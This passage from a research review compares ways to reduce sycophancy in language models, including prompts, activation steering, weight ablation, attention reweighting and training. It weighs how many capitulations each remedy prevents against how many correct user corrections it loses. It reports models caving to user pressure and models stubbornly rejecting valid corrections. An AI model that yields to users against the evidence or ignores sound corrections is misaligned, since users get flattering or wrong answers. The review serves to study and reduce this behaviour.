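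A proper test would compare models trained from the same base, which limits differences in size and knowledge. Each model would answer questions under pushback, with a matched control. It would also defend assigned sides against another model rather than a user, then give its sincere answer. If deference causes both behaviours, the models that yield most to users should also stick most closely to their assigned sides and be most influenced by them in their later answers. Training one of these models to resist users should then make it a less reliable advocate. If the tendencies are separate, yielding to users should not consistently predict either result, and the training should not affect the model's advocacy.

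The sibling models that resist users longest might also defend an assigned side most persistently. That would also point to a single tendency, but one of stubbornness rather than deference, and training a model to resist users could then make it more rigid when it argues an assigned side.

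## How can a model argue a side without losing accuracy?

A model that gives in to users less often may also have become worse at accepting correct objections. To judge a remedy, we therefore need to count both the capitulations it prevents and the correct objections it makes the model reject. Many of the experiments below counted only capitulations. Researchers also designed nearly all of these remedies for sycophancy or conformity, so we can mostly only infer how they apply to assigned stances.

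### Capitulations prevented and corrections lost

In a hypothetical example, two models each answer 100 questions and get 80 right, and a user then disputes every answer. The yielding model gives up 20 per cent of its correct answers and fixes 90 per cent of its mistakes. The stubborn model gives up 5 per cent of its correct answers and fixes 10 per cent of its mistakes. The table shows how many answers each model has correct at the end.

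| The user's challenges | Yielding model | Stubborn model |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong | 80 − 16 = 64 | 80 − 4 = 76 |
| Right wherever the model erred, wrong elsewhere | 80 − 16 + 18 = 82 | 80 − 4 + 2 = 78 |
| Right wherever the model erred, none elsewhere | 80 + 18 = 98 | 80 + 2 = 82 |

Which model does better depends on how often the user's challenges are right. The stubborn model finishes 12 answers ahead when every challenge is wrong, and the yielding model finishes 4 ahead when the user is right about all 20 mistakes. If the user disputes every answer, the two models tie when the user is right about exactly 15 of the 20 mistakes.

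Turning the yielding model into the stubborn one would prevent 12 capitulations but lose 16 corrections. A test made up only of wrong challenges would not measure those lost corrections. A selective model, as firm as the stubborn one and as open to correction as the yielding one, would finish with 94 correct answers in the second row.

As with a devil's advocate, challenges raise a model's accuracy only if it starts below a break-even point. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives this point as c / (c + k), where c is the share of wrong answers the model corrects and k is the share of correct answers it gives up. In the second row of the table, the break-even point is 82 per cent for the yielding model and 67 per cent for the stubborn one.

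Lee asked four small open models multiple-choice questions and then objected to their answers without giving a reason. When Qwen3-4B could use at most 96 tokens for its reply, it gave up 8.4 per cent of its correct answers on MMLU and corrected 12.3 per cent of its wrong ones, and its accuracy hardly changed. When it could use up to 1,024 tokens, it gave up 13.6 per cent of its correct answers and corrected 43.2 per cent of its wrong ones, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points.

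Some of that rise may not be due to the objection. The models gave their first answers without any reasoning, so the longer reply was also their first chance to work through the question. Lee didn't test whether they would correct themselves if given that chance without a challenge. The result still matters for testing remedies. Models make few corrections when their replies are short, so a test with short replies will understate how many corrections a remedy prevents.

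### Prompts that change the question

The simplest approach is to tell the model not to change its answer without a reason. When Lee tried this with Qwen3-4B, neither number changed measurably, though the replies in that test were short.

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, compared a plain instruction with a more elaborate prompt. They asked six models debatable yes/no questions, such as whether video games make children smarter, and added a remark that suggested one answer or the other. Their score is

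S = log₁₀ (share of "yes" when the user suggests yes / share of "yes" when the user suggests no)

A model that answers "yes" 60 per cent of the time after one remark and 30 per cent after the other scores 0.3, and a model that ignores the remark scores 0. The plain instruction was not to be sycophantic or let the user's premise influence the answer. It reduced the score moderately in some models but raised it in Llama 4 Scout, and it helped least when the user sounded certain.

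The other prompt had the model first state what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, then answer from general knowledge, answer while ignoring the remark, and make a final decision. The prompt included ten worked examples of this format. Most scores fell to nearly zero. The largest drop was for Claude Opus 4.6, from 1.40 to 0.02 for confident remarks. It had been saying "yes" 25 times as often when the user suggested it, and with this prompt it said "yes" about equally often either way.

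Two features of the design make it hard to attribute the results to the opposite assumption alone. The plain instruction required a one-word reply, so only the longer prompt let the models reason. Also, the first step in all ten worked examples gives the opposite of the user's suggested answer, which may teach a model to contradict people. This could explain why Claude Haiku 4.5 ended up leaning against confident users, with a score of −0.37.

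These questions have no correct answers, so a score near zero shows consistency but doesn't provide either of the two numbers. In a follow-up, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still responded to evidence for or against a claim with the longer prompt. This is encouraging, but the follow-up covered only one model and 100 questions.

Another approach is to turn the user's statement into a question before the model answers it. For *Ask Don't Tell* (2026), Dubois, Ududec and colleagues wrote 40 debatable questions and matching statements, such as "Al dente pasta is preferable to soft pasta". Two grader models scored replies by GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for flattery, excessive agreement and similar faults. Replies to questions scored near zero, while replies to statements scored much higher, especially when the user claimed to be convinced. The table compares the remedies on the study's statistical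 scale, on which only the differences between values are meaningful.

| What happened to the user's statement | Estimated sycophancy |
|---|---|
| No remedy | 1.13 |
| The model received an instruction not to be sycophantic | 0.51 |
| The model turned the statement into a question, then answered | 0.16 |
| A separate model wrote the question, and the answering model received only that | −0.55 |

The last version probably did best because the user's assertion was no longer in the context. Removing the assertion could also make the model miss a user's corrections, since a rewriter may remove a good reason along with the opinion. Dubois and colleagues did not test this. In its own summary, also titled *Ask Don't Tell*, the UK AI Security Institute notes that the study used artificial single messages on subjects without a clear factual answer.

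Only one of these prompting remedies was tested with assigned sides. Hong and colleagues found that asking the model to adopt a third-person perspective cut sycophancy by up to 63.8 per cent in their debates. The user never gave a reason for disagreeing, so the model could hold its position without ignoring any corrections.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* shows how a firm model can reject correct suggestions. It compared four frontier models on suggested answers, half of which were correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78 per cent. When the same suggestions came from a source that the researchers described as trustworthy, such as a textbook, the rates were 27 and 98 per cent. Opus 5 resembles the stubborn model in the example above and Sonnet 5 the yielding one, but these rates combine right and wrong suggestions,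 so they don't show which model ends up more accurate.

Prompts against sycophancy lowered both rates, even when the prompts mentioned only the user. Telling the models that a private grader, not the user, would see the answer made little difference. Promising privacy is therefore a poor substitute for removing the user's claim from the context.

### Warning a group about its members

Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues (2026), in *Too Polite to Disagree*, tested a remedy for sycophancy in groups of models. They first measured how readily each of six open models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, endorsed a user's wrong answer, and labelled the models from "least sycophantic" to "very sycophantic". The models then discussed whether a user's answer to an exam question was right, and each saw its peers' labels next to their latest answers. By the end of the discussion, the majority was right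 10.5 percentage points more often than in groups without labels. On 15 subjects not used to assign the labels, the gain was about 14 points.

The labels moved some influence from the small Llama models to the more reliable Qwen models. But the user was wrong every time, so anything that made the models more suspicious of the user would also have raised accuracy. The researchers' explanation of the labels mentioned "the user's incorrect stance", and random labels also reduced agreement with the user, though generally by less than the real ones. Because the user was never right, the experiment also couldn't measure how often the labels made models reject valid corrections.

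### Changing the model's internal state

Cox and colleagues used activation steering to push models towards wrong answers, but the method can also push models away from agreeing with users. For this use, the steering direction comes from comparing the model's internal state before replies that agree with a user with its state before replies that disagree.

Buchan steered Llama 3 8B away from agreement. On topics where the model had agreed with both of two opposite opinions, agreement fell by 89 per cent. Agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, also fell by 14 per cent, a drop Buchan could detect only by testing both stances. Under a neutral prompt that didn't tell the model to act as a friend, agreement with true statements fell from 100 to 70 per cent at half the steering strength. The model's internal state differed between agreeing with opposite opinions and agreeing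 with true statements, but the steering direction overlapped about equally with each.

Lee's steering had a similar drawback. At one setting, Qwen3-4B stopped giving up correct answers (from 6.1 per cent to none), but its corrections also fell, from 13.8 to 1.5 per cent, and its accuracy stayed the same. Lee then applied the steering only where a classifier predicted that the first answer was right. This raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points, compared with 6.9 points when the steering was based on which answers were actually right. Selective steering depends on identifying right answers, and a model that could do this reliably would have little need for steering.

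Removing weights from the model causes the same problem. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* also reports an experiment in which the researchers used only examples of sycophancy to choose 1,000 of a model's billions of weights, then set those weights to zero. The model gave in to users less, but it also accepted fewer helpful corrections from reliable sources.

He, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence*, had more success by treating different parts of the prompt differently. The model first quotes the passages in which the user applies pressure and those that contain relevant information. While it answers, the method then changes its attention, the weight each earlier token has in computing the next one. If a passage has a share s of the attention, multiplying its weight by λ gives

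new share = λs / (1 + (λ − 1)s)

A λ of 0.1 would cut a claim's share of the attention from 30 per cent to about 4 per cent. When a user and a supplied passage supported different answers, the share of replies that followed the user fell from 22.5 to 5.5 per cent, and the share that followed the passage rose from 44.0 to 58.2 per cent.

This shows that a model can become more resistant to pressure while also making more use of other text. It doesn't show that the model keeps its corrections, because He and colleagues used only questions that the model had first answered correctly. The passages supported a false answer, so "updating" here meant following the supplied text.

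### Training against capitulation

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured both numbers after training four small open models. If a model had answered a question correctly, a user pressed a wrong answer without evidence, and if it had answered incorrectly, it received a reference note supporting the correct answer. Firmness training taught the models to keep correct answers under pressure, while joint training also taught them to accept the note. The table shows the changes in Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points.

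| Questions | Capitulations, firmness training | Corrections, firmness training | Capitulations, joint training | Corrections, joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| Little-known facts | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| Fact-checking | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Numerical reasoning | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

The fact-checking row shows that a remedy can improve one measure without improving accuracy overall. Before training, the model answered about 63 per cent of the fact-checking questions correctly. If every correct answer were challenged with pressure and every wrong one with a note, firmness training would preserve about 21 correct answers per 100 questions but prevent about 20 corrections. The model's accuracy before any challenge also fell by 7.1 points.

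Joint training did much better in the first three rows, so the two goals are compatible at least some of the time. But it made the model give in more on numerical reasoning, and across the four models a trade-off remained in 7 of 16 combinations of model and question set. Firmness training made Qwen3-8B give in more often on all four question sets, although it had rarely given in before.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes another method, which trains a model to answer a question the same way whether or not the user has suggested an answer. The training uses the model's own reply to the plain question as the target, so it reinforces any mistake in that reply. The users in the training pairs always suggested wrong answers, so the model got no practice accepting a good suggestion. The researchers also checked its accuracy on plain questions, but that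 check can't show whether the model became less likely to accept a user's correction.

Shapira and colleagues propose changing preference training so that it doesn't increase a model's agreement with users, but otherwise keeps the model as close as possible to the one ordinary preference training produces. The change would not remove sycophancy the model had before that stage, and Huang and Cai's tests of model checkpoints suggest that most of a model's sycophancy is often already present by then.

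### A procedure for assigned stances

No remedy reliably separates firmness from stubbornness in a model, so it is safer to keep one-sided text apart from the model's sincere answer. For example, a council officer might want the strongest case for closing the high street to cars, and also want to know whether closure would hurt the shops. The model can respond to these two requests separately.

The officer first asks about the shops in a new conversation, without mentioning the brief. Because answers vary, the officer asks several times and saves each reply with the model's stated confidence. The officer then has the model write the case for closure in a second conversation and the case against it in a third. Neither of these conversations includes the saved answers or the other brief.

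Next, a person or another model with access to search checks each factual claim without knowing which side it supports. The checker also looks for important facts that appear in one brief but not the other.

Finally, the model reads the question and both checked briefs in a new conversation and gives its answer. Each brief should have a label saying it was commissioned, since the model may otherwise take the argument for a sincere opinion. The saved answers stay out of this conversation, because a model that sees its earlier answer corrects fewer of its mistakes. The table shows how much of this procedure researchers have tested.

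| Step | Status | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Record a neutral answer first | Tested as a measurement, inferred as a safeguard | Carro and colleagues used repeated neutral questions to find each model's own position |
| Write each side in a separate context | Inferred | In the study by Dubois and colleagues, rewriting in a separate step beat rewriting in the same context |
| Check claims independently | Checking tested, benefit to the final answer inferred | In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, an automatic check did about as well as human fact-checkers |
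| Decide in a fresh context | Partly tested | Debates often helped less informed human judges, but lowered the accuracy of some model judges |

If the final answer differs from the saved one, the officer should look for a checked claim that explains the change. Sales figures from similar towns would justify changing the answer, but a better-written brief would not. If there is no such claim, the officer can keep the saved answer or consult someone who knows the subject. This rule is also an inference.

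Researchers could test the whole procedure on questions with known answers by counting how many correct neutral answers it makes wrong and how many wrong ones it corrects. If 80 of 100 neutral answers are correct, and the procedure makes 4 of them wrong and corrects 7 others, it finishes with 83 correct answers. For a fair comparison, the model should also get the same number of further attempts at the neutral question, because models change many answers just by reconsidering them.

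An officer who needs only the brief can skip the final decision, but the claims still need checking. If only the answer matters, assigning sides is unnecessary, and collaborative debate or a majority vote over several neutral answers is safer.
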